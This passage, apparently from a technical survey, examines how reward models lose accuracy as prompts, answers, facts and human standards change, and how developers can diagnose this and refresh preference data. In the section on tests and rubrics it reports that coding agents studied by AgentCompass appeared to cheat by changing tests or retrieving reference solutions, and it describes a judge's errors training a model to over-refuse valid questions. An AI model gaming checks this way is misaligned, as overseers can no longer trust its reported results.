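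The untrained judges also lost 3 to 5 points, although they had no judging data that could go out of date. Stronger models' mistakes are presumably harder to spot, so a fall between two test sets is not enough to prove that a judge has gone out of date. When the researchers trained the Llama judge only on examples of good judgments, its accuracy fell from 46.1% to 41.9% between the two test sets. Training it on stronger models' answers raised the lower figure to just 42.2%, which suggests that nearly all of the fall came from the difference in difficulty.

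Across all judges and training methods, the retraining gain ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points on the math problems and from 1.3 to 4.4 points on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. These gains are smaller than Meta's 12 to 17 points, though the scoring rules differ. The questions and correct answers in this experiment stayed the same, so the standards could not have changed. At Meta, the conversations and responses changed together, and people's preferences may have changed too.

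LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* that a reward model lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and lost more on unfamiliar answers, though their experiment did not involve dates. A developer who tests a reward model on new prompts should therefore include answers from the current policy, because a test with older answers could underestimate the loss of accuracy.

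### New prompts in a benchmark need not be recent

Public benchmarks for reward models also add new prompts, but usually to avoid overlap with training data. Many older benchmarks took prompts from tests that developers also use to evaluate chatbots, so a reward model can do well partly because it was trained on the same questions. To avoid this, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) took about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from unreleased WildChat conversations. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

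That fall does not measure ageing, because an unreleased conversation can be as old as one that researchers published years ago. The new benchmark's format is also harder. The original tests whether a reward model scores one good answer above one bad answer, while RewardBench 2 mostly uses one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. A reward model that gets 90% of single comparisons right would get all three right only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent, a fall of 17 points from the format alone. The real effect is probably smaller, because a good answer that easily beats one bad answer will often beat the others too.

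The topics are also harder. To test whether reward models notice exact instructions, Malik and colleagues added requirements to users' prompts, such as answering without the letter "u". The best overall model scored 66% on these prompts and 97% on safety prompts. The low score could reflect a longstanding weakness in checking small details, which a new reward model might share.

RewardBench 2 is still useful for choosing between reward models, since its unseen prompts make memorized questions less of a concern. To test how reward models age, its maintainers would have to date the prompts and report accuracy by month, keeping the format the same and the mix of topics similar. They would also need answers from the models in use each month. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly notes that during training, a reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the training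 prompts, so its accuracy on other prompts and answers can be misleading.

### Fourteen weekly batches for Llama 2

Meta collected enough data for a much larger test by date. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on an earlier family of language models, describes 14 weekly batches of preference pairs, more than 1.4 million in total. Meta set aside 1,000 pairs from each batch for testing. It also warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if the model isn't trained on answers from the latest chatbot, so it collected new pairs with the latest version before each round of training.

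The published results don't show how quickly this happens. Meta combined the test pairs from different weeks, and its final helpfulness model scored 63.2% on the helpfulness pairs. Accuracy rose as the reward models trained on more weeks of data, but each added week made the training set both larger and more recent. Testing each older model separately on each later batch would have produced 91 results, compared with six for each kind of pair at Meta's social chat project.

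Even those 91 results would have needed careful interpretation, because the later pairs were harder. Meta first asked annotators to write simple prompts and then gradually more complex ones. As the chatbot improved, its two answers also became more alike, and annotators more often reported little or no difference between them. The final helpfulness model's accuracy depended heavily on this:

| How much better the preferred answer was | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
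|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

If an early batch had equal numbers of pairs in the four groups, this model would score 66.0% on it. If the groups made up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of a later batch, in the same order, the model would score 61.7%. Its overall score would fall by more than four points even though its accuracy within each group stayed the same. Developers can check for this by asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer and comparing the model's accuracy on old and new pairs with the same rating. This check is imperfect because annotators may start to use the ratings differently as they get used to better answers.

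The amount of training data needs a similar check. *Llama 2*'s first three batches contained about 53,000 pairs in total, while the fourteenth alone contained about 249,000. A reward model trained on all 14 batches would probably beat one trained on the first three even if preferences and answers had never changed. To separate recency from quantity, a developer could train one model on 50,000 early pairs and another on 50,000 recent ones, then test both on a later batch than either was trained on. If a model is tested on two batches of 1,000 pairs each, a difference of less than about four points in its accuracy could be chance. Comparing two models on the same test pairs usually makes smaller differences detectable, because both get the same easy and hard examples.

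## Finding what caused the loss of accuracy

A developer who finds that a reward model has lost accuracy needs to know why before choosing a remedy. Nie and colleagues report Meta's test by date, in which prompts and answers changed together, so one can't tell from the scores alone which change mattered more.

### Crossing prompts with answers

The developer can separate the causes with four small test sets. Two use prompts from the old dataset, and two use prompts from recent traffic. In each pair, one set has answers from the old policy and the other has answers from the current policy. The same people judge all four sets during the same weeks, in random order and without knowing which policy produced each answer.

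An old reward model might get these results, which are invented:

| | Old policy's answers | Current policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts | 74% | 63% |
| New prompts | 70% | 58% |

The reward model's accuracy falls by 16 points when both the prompts and the answers are new. It falls by 4 points when only the prompts are new and by 11 when only the answers are, so the remaining point appears only when both change. Splitting that point evenly attributes 4.5 points of the loss to the prompts and 11.5 to the answers. Each figure is also the average of that change's effect with and without the other change.

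With 1,000 pairs in each set, the 4.5 and the 11.5 would each have a margin of error of about three points. The extra point would have a margin of about six, so the developer should not try to explain it.

Reweighting the results on the old prompts and answers to match today's mix of topics shows how much of the loss from new prompts comes from the change in mix. If reweighting lowers accuracy from 74% to 73%, the change in mix accounts for 1 of the 4 points lost, and unfamiliar requests within topics account for the other 3.

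Training a second reward model on recent pairs as well as old ones can show how much of the loss from new answers comes from harder comparisons. Suppose the second model also scores 74% on the old prompts with old answers, but 66% on the old prompts with new answers. Then 3 of the 11 points come from the old model's lack of recent data, and the other 8 come from harder comparisons.

The test requires a working copy of the old policy, so companies should keep one when they retire a model. Even with a copy, some combinations of prompt and policy make little sense. If the old policy could not use tools, both of its answers to "Update this website and check that it works" would be failures, and the developer would learn little from a choice between them. The developer should treat such requests as a new kind of task instead of trying to split the loss of accuracy on them between prompts and answers.

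Long conversations also make it hard to separate changes in prompts from changes in answers, because the prompt includes the chatbot's earlier replies and a new policy therefore changes both. Nie and colleagues attribute their reward models' near-random scores on interactive pairs to how these conversations change. A developer can avoid the problem by running the test only on opening messages, but this misses anything that goes wrong later in a conversation.

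### Judging the old pairs again

All four sets have current judgments, so the 16-point loss doesn't include the effect of any change in standards. To measure that effect, the developer can build the set of old prompts and old answers from held-out pairs in the original dataset, then compare the new judgments with the original ones. If the reward model agrees with 77% of the original judgments and 74% of the new ones, the different judgments account for another 3 points, bringing the total loss to 19.

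Those 3 points don't prove that standards have changed. The new judges may be different people, follow different instructions or pay less attention. Even when Anthropic's pairs were new, its researchers often disagreed with the crowdworkers' choices.

The direction of the reversals is more informative than their number. Suppose the new judges reverse 200 of 1,000 choices. If the reversals are accidents, about as many should move from the longer answer to the shorter one as the other way, and each count should usually fall between 86 and 114. If 140 reversals favor the shorter answer and 60 favor the longer one, the new judges like short answers more than the original judges did. Rehiring some of the original judges would show whether people changed their minds or the developer hired people with different tastes.

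### Evidence on new prompts and new answers

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested both shifts separately. They compared ordinary reward models with the scores implied by direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that trains a policy directly on preference pairs. A policy trained this way can also score an answer:

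score = β × log(probability of the answer after training ÷ probability before training)

To test the effect of new prompts, the researchers trained models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles, using judgments from the same group of people. To test the effect of new answers, they trained models on UltraFeedback and tested them on its prompts with answers from two versions of Llama 3 8B. Ordinary reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit scores in both tests. The tests used different datasets, so they can't show whether new prompts or new answers reduce accuracy more.

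Lin and colleagues also tested models on different preference datasets, where both the prompts and the answers changed. Ordinary reward models lost 3 to 14 points of accuracy on average, depending on the training data and the underlying language model. DPO's implicit scores lost 7.5 to 18.5 points. This affected the chatbots trained with them. After two further rounds of training on new prompts, a small chatbot's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% when the researchers used an ordinary reward model to choose the better answers, but only to 11.1% when they used DPO's implicit scores.

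In a later experiment, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both types of reward model on UltraFeedback, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then had GPT-4.1 reword the test answers or translate them into French or Spanish. The prompts stayed the same, as did which answers were preferred, so the experiment isolates the change in wording or language.

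| Test pairs | Ordinary reward models | DPO's implicit scores |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback with reworded or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The ordinary reward models lost 8.7 points of accuracy when only the language of the answers changed. This is a narrow test of response shift, because a new policy usually changes the content too. On math and code, where prompts and answers both differed from the training data, the ordinary models fell 13.1 points below their UltraFeedback score, while DPO's implicit scores rose by 7.4. These pairs were therefore not harder for every model. DPO's advantage there also means Lin and colleagues' preference for ordinary reward models doesn't hold for every shift.

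A reward model trained on one subject can be very accurate on that subject and much less accurate on others. When Razin and colleagues trained ordinary reward models only on math, the models were right on 97.1% of new math pairs but only 50.5% of chat and code pairs.

*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of response shift outside a laboratory, in Amazon's translation service. Its preference pairs came from human editors correcting an older system's translations. The corrected versions were better than the originals, so the recorded preferences were still right. But the newer model, GPT-OSS 120B, already wrote better translations than the corrected ones in most respects. The corrected ones were still better in a few, such as following the company's style guide.

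Standard DPO on these pairs changed the share of Hindi translations that passed all seven quality checks by −0.4 points, well within random variation. Dhaipule and colleagues then used a method that tends to make both old translations less likely, penalizing the rejected one more, and discourages the model from moving away from its own translations. This raised the share by 14.9 points for Hindi and 4.6 for Turkish. Professional translators who judged the Hindi output found a similar gain of 13.8 points. However, the share that passed the check for mistranslations and omissions fell by 5.4 points, so the old pairs helped with style but not with every aspect of quality.

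Adding more pairs from the old policy may not help either. Ackermann and colleagues show that a reward model trained on pairs from the old policy is not guaranteed to approach the right scores for a later policy, however many it trains on.

Response shift does not always make a reward less reliable, though. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B with a reward from a language-model judge that estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then compared the reward with an answer key for all 25,600 answers in a run. Throughout the 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. This is weaker evidence about open-ended requests, because the training was short and the questions had known answers.

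### Reward models on agentic tasks

Chat data usually contains few tool calls or long agent sessions, so a reward model trained on it may be weak on agentic tasks from the day its training ends. This weakness matters more as people use agents more.

*ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on single tool calls. Its benchmark, FC-RewardBench, contains 1,500 requests, each with a correct call and an incorrect one. In 650 of the incorrect calls, the error is a wrong value, such as five players instead of six. The researchers tested eight reward models that do well on RewardBench, which covers chat, reasoning and safety. Most did poorly on tool calls, while all six language models used as judges scored above 80%.

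The judges were larger than most of the reward models, so size could explain part of the gap. But the researchers' own reward model, with 14 billion parameters and 180,000 training examples of tool use, did better than judges with up to 685 billion parameters, which suggests that the lack of relevant training data mattered more than size. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), which tests the scoring of individual steps, similarly found that larger and more capable models do better but still need specialized training.

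FC-RewardBench may even be too easy. A separate paper with the same short title, *ToolRM* (2025), criticizes it for covering only single-turn tasks and for using wrong calls that strong reward models can easily spot. Its own benchmark has 2,983 pairs and 20 types of error.

For code, reward models seem to have learned much more about whether a program works than about whether it is well written. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested existing reward models on about 8,900 code pairs in eight programming languages, some of them taken from changes that developers had accepted into GitHub projects. The test covered correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security, and the models had limited ability on everything except correctness. Older benchmarks would have missed this because they mostly compare working and faulty Python solutions to elementary or dated contest problems.

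Scoring a whole agent session is harder still. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of sessions. In each pair, two agents receive the same request and tools, and one handles the task better. The table shows the accuracy of selected reward models and judges, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Type | Overall | Recovering from errors | Refusing unsafe requests |
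|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 69.2% | 69.8% | 58.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | Reward model | 66.5% | 75.4% | 56.9% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 52.8% | 49.3% | 54.9% |
| Qwen-Plus | Judge | 70.0% | 73.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | Judge | 68.5% | 69.4% | 84.8% |

The best reward model was almost as accurate overall as the best judge. Reward models did relatively well on recovery from errors, perhaps because error messages are easy to recognize. They were barely better than guessing on refusals. That category has only 51 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of 10 to 14 points, but the gap between GPT-5 and the reward models is too large to be explained by this.

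Some judges preferred a session that completed the user's original plan even though the user had since changed it. Others preferred unnecessary tool calls to a direct answer, or gave credit for repeating a call that had just failed. An agent trained on these preferences could learn to take actions that don't help the user.

Several judges and reward models also scored below chance on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens. The exact scores are uncertain because few pairs can be that long, given that sessions in the longest category average about 6,500 tokens. Panels of language models produced the labels and may have favored some judges. Two people who reviewed 291 of the pairs agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa was 0.71 to 0.86), but this does not measure how often they agreed with the final labels.

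### Tests and rubrics in place of learned preferences

Developers can avoid some of these problems by checking an agent's work directly. Paul and colleagues report that developers training models to code usually run the program against test cases instead of using a reward model. A function that should return 12 but returns 13 fails the test, and that result doesn't depend on what people preferred in 2022.

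Tests cover only what their writers thought to check, so a program can pass while being slow, insecure or hard for the next programmer to understand. Tests also require code that runs, which rules out much real software unless the developer reproduces everything it depends on. Language models can write missing tests, but these are sometimes wrong. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) notes that code changes accepted by a benchmark's tests can still fail a project's broader tests.

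Agents can also pass without doing the work. *AgentCompass* (2026) found that most of the models it examined appeared to cheat, for example by changing the tests or retrieving the reference solution. It counted any behavior that looked like cheating, even without proof that it affected the result.

A reward model can help when running the code is impractical. *SWE-RM* (2025) trains one that reads only the record of a coding agent's finished session and predicts whether the agent solved the task. The score is learned, but it predicts success instead of a person's preference.

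A rubric, a written list of criteria for a judge to apply, can cover more than tests can. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) compares several rubrics for coding agents, including a fixed list based on real sessions between people and agents, and a list that a language model writes for each task after inspecting the project. A judge can also compare the agent's work with a reference solution. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) uses a 1-to-5 scale of this kind as a baseline. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that grading against a single reference solution penalizes other solutions that are just as good.

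Rubrics can go out of date too. A rule that every code change needs a detailed explanation might have suited users in 2024 but could annoy them two years later. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends treating rubrics, judging prompts and thresholds as parts of the reward and recording their versions. Changing a rubric takes much less work than collecting thousands of new pairs, but someone still has to find out what users want. No test can settle whether a user would rather have an agent ask a question first or make a reasonable guess.

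### Facts newer than the reward model

A reward model may have no information about events after its training. Most of its general information comes from the language model it started from, whose training text may end well before the preference data does. If one answer names the winner of a recent election and the other names the previous officeholder, the reward model may score the outdated answer higher.

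No published work seems to measure how often reward models mark down true answers for this reason. The closest evidence concerns language models that grade factual answers. *LLMLagBench* (2025) uses questions about dated events to estimate when a model's knowledge ends, and warns that its grader can give high marks to plausible but outdated answers. For example, the boxer George Foreman died on March 21, 2025, but a grader that relies on older information can give a high mark to "George Foreman is still alive as of 2025."

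Clear criteria can largely prevent such mistakes. The judge in *BlindToChange* (2026) used such criteria to grade answers about deaths and terms of office. All the events were too recent for the tested models to have learned about in training. A person applied the same criteria to 800 of these answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge on 794. An ordinary reward model has no such criteria because it receives only the prompt and the answer.

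A few mistaken verdicts can have a large effect during training. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue (2026) used a language-model judge to train a model that could answer questions or say it didn't know. The judge wrongly rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states. The trained model then refused 98% of new questions of this type, but the problem was not visible in overall accuracy or refusal rates. In another test, Yue changed only those 12 verdicts by hand, and refusals rose from 5% to 90%.

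The model could still name 94% of the capitals correctly when Yue prevented it from replying "I don't know". If a reward model gave low scores to true answers about recent elections, a chatbot might similarly learn to avoid questions about elections in general. This is an extrapolation from Yue's study of historical capitals, but it is a good reason to check accuracy on recent facts separately.

A developer could run that check by writing pairs of answers about events from each month, with one answer true, the other outdated, and both in the same style. A drop in accuracy around the date the training data ends would suggest that the reward model lacks the facts. Some pairs should be about things that have not changed, with a false report of a change as the wrong answer. Otherwise, a reward model could score well by always choosing the answer that reports a change. The developer could then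 repeat the test with a reliable news report in the prompt. If this restores accuracy, the reward model can use current facts and only needs access to them.

### Changed standards or noise

People can also reverse a judgment without any new facts. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients could differ in eight ways, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each over as long as two weeks.

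Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the details and the positions of the patients so that participants would be less likely to remember their earlier answers. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. People changed their answers more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

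People can change their answer without changing their preference. If someone sees two patients as almost equally deserving, a small lapse of attention can change which one they choose. Suppose a person always prefers patient A but picks B by accident 10% of the time. Two of their answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). New judgments of old preference pairs will also contain accidental reversals, especially when the two responses are close in quality.

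Keswani and colleagues found signs of change over time. They trained a model on each person's choices from one session and tested it on later ones. For the 153 people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both relatively unstable, the model's errors grew with time when it had trained on the first, third or fourth session. When it had trained on the second, the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Errors grew less for other participants.

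Tiredness could also cause the loss of accuracy. If people chose more carelessly in later sessions, their choices would become harder for any model to predict, including one trained on recent data. Testing a model trained on a late session against early choices would help to separate the explanations, because it should be less accurate on those choices only if preferences had really changed.

Some people also seemed to consider fewer details as the study went on. They might have worked out what mattered to them, or they might have grown tired of the kidney questions. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers often can't tell the reason from choices alone, and recommend asking people to explain their choices. The participants were not doctors and the choices were hypothetical, so the 6–20% range is a poor estimate for chatbot answers.

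A developer can measure noise by showing judges some pairs twice in one day and again six months later. If judges contradict themselves on 18% of pairs within a day and 25% after six months, only the 7-point difference suggests lasting change. Shuffling the answers and mixing in other pairs would make it harder for judges to repeat a choice from memory.

A change in one user's preferences also needs a different response from a change across users in general. Retraining a shared reward model won't help a chatbot detect that one person has stopped eating meat. The chatbot has to find this in the user's history, which is still difficult. On *HorizonBench* (2026), a test with long histories and changing preferences, the best of 25 models chose the right answer 52.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

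### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Test result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls on new prompts, and reweighting by topic reproduces the fall | A different mix of familiar requests | Reweight old pairs if each topic has enough of them |
| Accuracy falls on new prompts within the same topics | Unfamiliar requests | Collect pairs for recent prompts |
| The reward model does poorly on agent tasks | Too little relevant training data | Collect agent pairs, and use tests or rubrics where they fit |
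| Accuracy falls on new answers, but a retrained model does better | Response shift | Judge answers from the current policy |
| Accuracy falls just as much for a retrained model | Closer or noisier comparisons | Use a stronger reward model or more judges per pair |
| Accuracy falls on recent events, and a news report restores it | Missing facts | Give the reward model or judge current sources |
| Judges reverse old choices mostly in one direction | Changed standards or different judges | Once repeat judgments confirm a change, judge affected pairs again or give them less weight |
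| Judges reverse old choices equally in both directions | Noise | Get more judgments per pair |

In the invented example, new answers account for 11.5 of the 16 points lost, but retraining recovered only 3 of the 11 points lost on old prompts with new answers. Most of that loss comes from comparisons that are harder for both models, so it would be sensible to test a stronger reward model before committing the whole budget to new judgments.

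If recent prompts are available, the current policy should answer those instead of old ones. A judgment costs about the same either way, and using a recent prompt produces a pair that covers both new prompts and new answers. Reusing old prompts makes more sense when privacy rules or a lack of user permission limit the supply of recent ones.

The four test sets have 1,000 pairs each, so the full test takes 4,000 judgments, and few developers will repeat it every week. Between full tests, they can watch signals that take less work to collect. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* suggests tracking how scores are distributed, how often different checks disagree, and which answers get unusually high rewards with little independent support. If any of these changes suddenly, the developer can run the full test early.

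## Collecting fresh prompts and judgments

When tests show that a reward model needs newer data, the developer has to turn recent conversations into judged pairs. Nie and colleagues describe in detail how Meta did this for its social chat characters, and most of the steps would also work for a general assistant.

### From live traffic to a batch of prompts

Meta's characters take part in millions of conversations, far more than annotators could read. Before annotators see any text, Meta uses classifiers and fixed rules to remove conversations that are unsafe or could identify someone. Strict filtering can distort the mix of requests in a batch. A request to rewrite a letter to a landlord is more likely to contain a name and address than a request for a joke, so a developer who discards every conversation with personal details will collect too few requests about letters. Replacing the details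 with invented ones would keep these requests in the batch.

Meta then removes near-duplicates. A small model called DRAMA-1B converts each prompt into an embedding, and a clustering program drops prompts that lie very close to others. Annotators can then spend their time on varied requests instead of hundreds of versions of the same greeting. Removing near-duplicates also changes the mix of requests. If requests for pictures make up 10% of traffic, and half of them are redundant but no other prompts are, their share falls to 5.3%.

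In the final step, Meta restores the balance by sampling from different groups of conversations so that their shares match either the original traffic or targets chosen in advance. At least 10% of the batch must be first turns, because first impressions matter so much. No character can supply more than 3% of the conversations. Meta also controls or monitors language, region, the user's purpose, conversation length, and the quality and difficulty of the prompt.

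Rules like these can make a batch very different from actual traffic. If conversations averaged 20 user messages, first turns would make up 5% of messages, and the 10% minimum would double their share. The cap would cut a character with 12% of the traffic to 3% of the batch. A general assistant has no characters, but its developer could put a similar cap on each account and each reused template.

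Hard prompts are worth finding, but a low score from the reward model doesn't identify them reliably. When Meta picked prompts with the lowest average scores for reinforcement learning, it got four times too many role-play and romantic prompts, because longer conversations tend to score lower whatever their difficulty. Meta then had the chatbot write several responses to each prompt and instead chose prompts whose responses got widely different scores. An outdated reward model may still miss the conversations most useful for updating it, since it could give similar scores to good and bad responses to an unfamiliar request, so it makes sense to choose part of every batch at random.

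### Who judges and what they compare

Meta's annotators judge responses in stored conversations and in their own live chats. The prompts in stored conversations are close to what users ask, but the annotator has to guess what the user wanted. Annotators know what they wanted in their own chats, but those prompts come from paid workers rather than ordinary users.

Even experts find it hard to guess what someone else wanted. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected votes from people who asked chatbots their own questions and compared two answers. Three experts reviewed 100 of these comparisons. Excluding ties, they agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement comes from users overlooking mistakes, so the user's vote is not always the better label.

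Meta's annotators rank responses, answer questions about their quality, and rewrite poor ones. Two of the questions stayed in use throughout development: whether the character wrongly refused a request, and whether it repeated a stock phrase. In separate live chats, annotators mildly challenge a character to see whether it sticks to its description.

The two responses also need to differ enough to be worth comparing. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike, so Bai and colleagues had several snapshots of their chatbot, including some from earlier rounds of training, answer crowdworkers at the same time. For Llama 3, Meta took the two answers to each prompt from two different models (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). For the social characters, Meta draws responses from a pool of models or has a model rewrite them following experts' instructions. It then filters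 the pairs by how much the responses differ in length and emoji count, so the reward model is less likely to learn to favor long or cheerful text.

Developers must also decide how many people judge each pair. Meta's experiment used three annotators per pair and compared three ways of using their choices in training. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary reward model, and of one that reads both responses together, on test pairs where all three annotators agreed.

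| Labels used in training | Ordinary reward model | Model that reads both responses |
|---|---|---|
| None from this experiment | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| Only pairs on which all three agreed | 70.9% | 72.9% |
| All three choices for every pair | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| One choice per pair, picked at random | 71.0% | 72.5% |

One judgment per pair worked about as well as three, at a third of the cost. A developer who can afford 30,000 judgments would usually do better to train on 30,000 pairs than on 10,000 pairs judged three times each. Repeated judgments are more valuable in the test set, where noisy labels had hidden nearly all the improvement from training.

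This result comes from judgments of how engaging responses are. Nie and colleagues warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. Meta kept only high-agreement examples when it trained characters to decide when to send an image.

### Matching traffic or favoring growing uses

A batch that matches current traffic gives a direct estimate of the reward model's overall accuracy, but it can contain too few pairs on smaller topics. A random batch of 10,000 requests from consumer ChatGPT in September 2026 would include about 460 for technical help, enough to measure accuracy on that topic to within about four percentage points. Collecting 1,000 technical help pairs instead would reduce the margin to under three points. The developer could then give each of these pairs a weight of 0.46 when calculating overall accuracy, as long as the dataset records how each prompt entered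 the sample.

Growing uses should make up a larger share of new preference pairs than of current traffic, because the model trained on those pairs will answer later requests. On OpenRouter, the agentic share of tokens more than doubled in the four months to April 2026, so a batch that matched December's traffic would have had far too little agentic work by April. The developer could aim for the mix of uses expected halfway through the time the next model will be in use.

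Forecasts can be wrong, as one based on the brief jump in that share in May 2025 would have been. But collecting too many pairs for one use is usually easier to correct than collecting too few, because the developer can give surplus pairs less weight, while no weighting can replace pairs that were never collected.

Developers can also target known weaknesses. As Llama 3 improved, Meta made the prompts more complex in areas where the model lagged. The social characters often replied in English to people writing in Hindi, partly because the reward model favored English responses to Hindi prompts. Meta collected extra preference pairs to correct this and added examples from live failures to the chatbot's training data. The share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. The drop can't be attributed to the extra pairs alone, but a batch that matched traffic might have contained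 too few Hindi conversations to fix the reward model.

New users need separate attention because they may want different things from existing users. Random sampling by message gives them little influence, since someone trying a chatbot may send only two messages while a heavy user can send hundreds. Recording each account's age would let a developer check whether the batch includes enough people in their first week. Requiring a minimum share of first turns doesn't guarantee enough new users, because long-standing users start new conversations too.

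### Keeping batches comparable

A developer can track changes in answers and judgments by including the same old prompts in every batch. For example, annotators might rejudge the same 500 old pairs of answers in each round. If their agreement with the original choices falls from 78% to 77% and then to 70%, the annotators or their standards have probably changed, and the developer should find out which before training on the new batch.

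A second set of 500 old prompts, answered each time by the current policy, would show how the answers are changing. Together the two sets would take 1,000 judgments, or 10% of a round of 10,000. The developer must keep both sets out of training, or the reward model would gradually memorize them.

Keeping the written instructions the same also helps, as it did across Meta's four batches. When the instructions have to change, the developer can ask annotators to judge a few hundred pairs under both versions to measure how many choices the new wording reverses.

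Different annotators can apply the same instructions differently. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) warns that human labels may be inconsistent if the group of annotators changes between batches, and partly for this reason it uses a reward model instead of people in its experiments. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, had each annotator rate and rank 100 samples that experts had already labeled, and only those who agreed with the experts often enough could move on to live work. Repeating such a test at every refresh would detect changes in the workforce. The expert labels also need occasional review, or the test will exclude annotators whose choices reflect what users now want.

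### How often developers refresh their data

Developers report how often they collect judgments and update their models in different units. Bai and colleagues updated Anthropic's reward models and policies roughly weekly in 2022. For Llama 2, Meta collected judgments weekly but trained only five successive versions of the chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

More recent reports show a much wider range. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, updates its coding model several times a day based on users' reactions. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) uses the number of training runs and candidates to measure the pace of work on a model that suggests edits as programmers type.

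| Project | What changed | Disclosed pace | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Reward models and policies, with new pairs | Roughly weekly | Bai and colleagues |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Preference pairs | 14 weekly batches | Meta |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Preference pairs and chatbot | Six rounds | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Meta's social characters, March 2024 to March 2025 | Chatbot | 15 versions, 12 to 41 days apart | Nie and colleagues |
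| Meta's social characters, September to December 2024 | Preference pairs | Four batches, 25 to 41 days apart | Nie and colleagues |
| Cursor's Composer, 2026 | Policy, from users' reactions | As often as every five hours | Jackson and colleagues |
| GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions, 2026 | Candidate models | 24 candidates in live tests over two phases | *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* |

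The table doesn't show that developers now refresh preference pairs faster than in 2022. Cursor's five-hour cycle doesn't require anyone to compare two answers, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a company could collect new judgments. The entries for Llama 3 and Copilot give numbers of rounds and candidates, which can't be converted into days.

Meta's dates allow one estimate of how quickly new judgments can reach users. Each of the four batches of preference pairs from late 2024 is dated exactly seven days before the chatbot's next release. If those releases used the new pairs, Meta needed only a week to train on them and deploy the result. Meta would then have spent most of the 25 to 41 days between batches collecting the data.

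*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) explains that when developers repeatedly collect answers from the latest version of a chatbot and retrain from scratch, doing this more often improves the chatbot more but requires more training runs. The paper proposes updating the existing models a little at a time as new choices arrive.

Collecting judgments and retraining don't have to follow the same schedule. A team that can afford 10,000 judgments a quarter could collect about 770 a week and retrain only when a test on recent pairs shows a substantial loss. Weekly collection would spread the prompts across weekends, school holidays and news events. It would also mean the team always had a recent test set, whereas a quarterly batch would be three months old by the time the next one arrived. The team should keep part of the budget for sudden changes, such as the launch of an image generator, because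 weekly collection alone can't respond to them.

### Conversations that developers can't use

A company may be unable to train on some of its most important traffic. Users can opt out, and contracts may exclude business customers' conversations. The company could then have many consumer questions but few examples of the work its customers pay for.

A developer can hire people from the relevant occupations to write realistic requests. Annotators wrote the prompts for Llama 2's preference pairs. This approach avoids using customers' messages, but it depends on the annotators knowing what people ask. An accountant can probably recreate a typical tax question more easily than the messy folder of spreadsheets that comes with it. The developer could also pay a few customers to share complete tasks under a separate agreement.

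Employees are a convenient source of feedback, but few may reply. During an internal test of the Copilot model, Microsoft surveyed about 200 of the most active users of inline suggestions. Only 25 replied, and 22 of them noticed no difference in quality from previous weeks. They were comparing the new model with their memory of the old one, so the survey could easily have missed a small improvement or decline. Showing them suggestions from both models side by side would have been a more sensitive test.

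Long agent sessions make expert judgments expensive. At 80 minutes for a pair of typical Claude Code sessions, judging 1,000 pairs would take about 1,330 hours, or a full week's work for 33 people. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $133,000, compared with about $2,800 for 1,000 pairs of short chat replies. Few developers could afford to judge every agent task this way each month, and those who can may still struggle to find enough experts in a specialized field.

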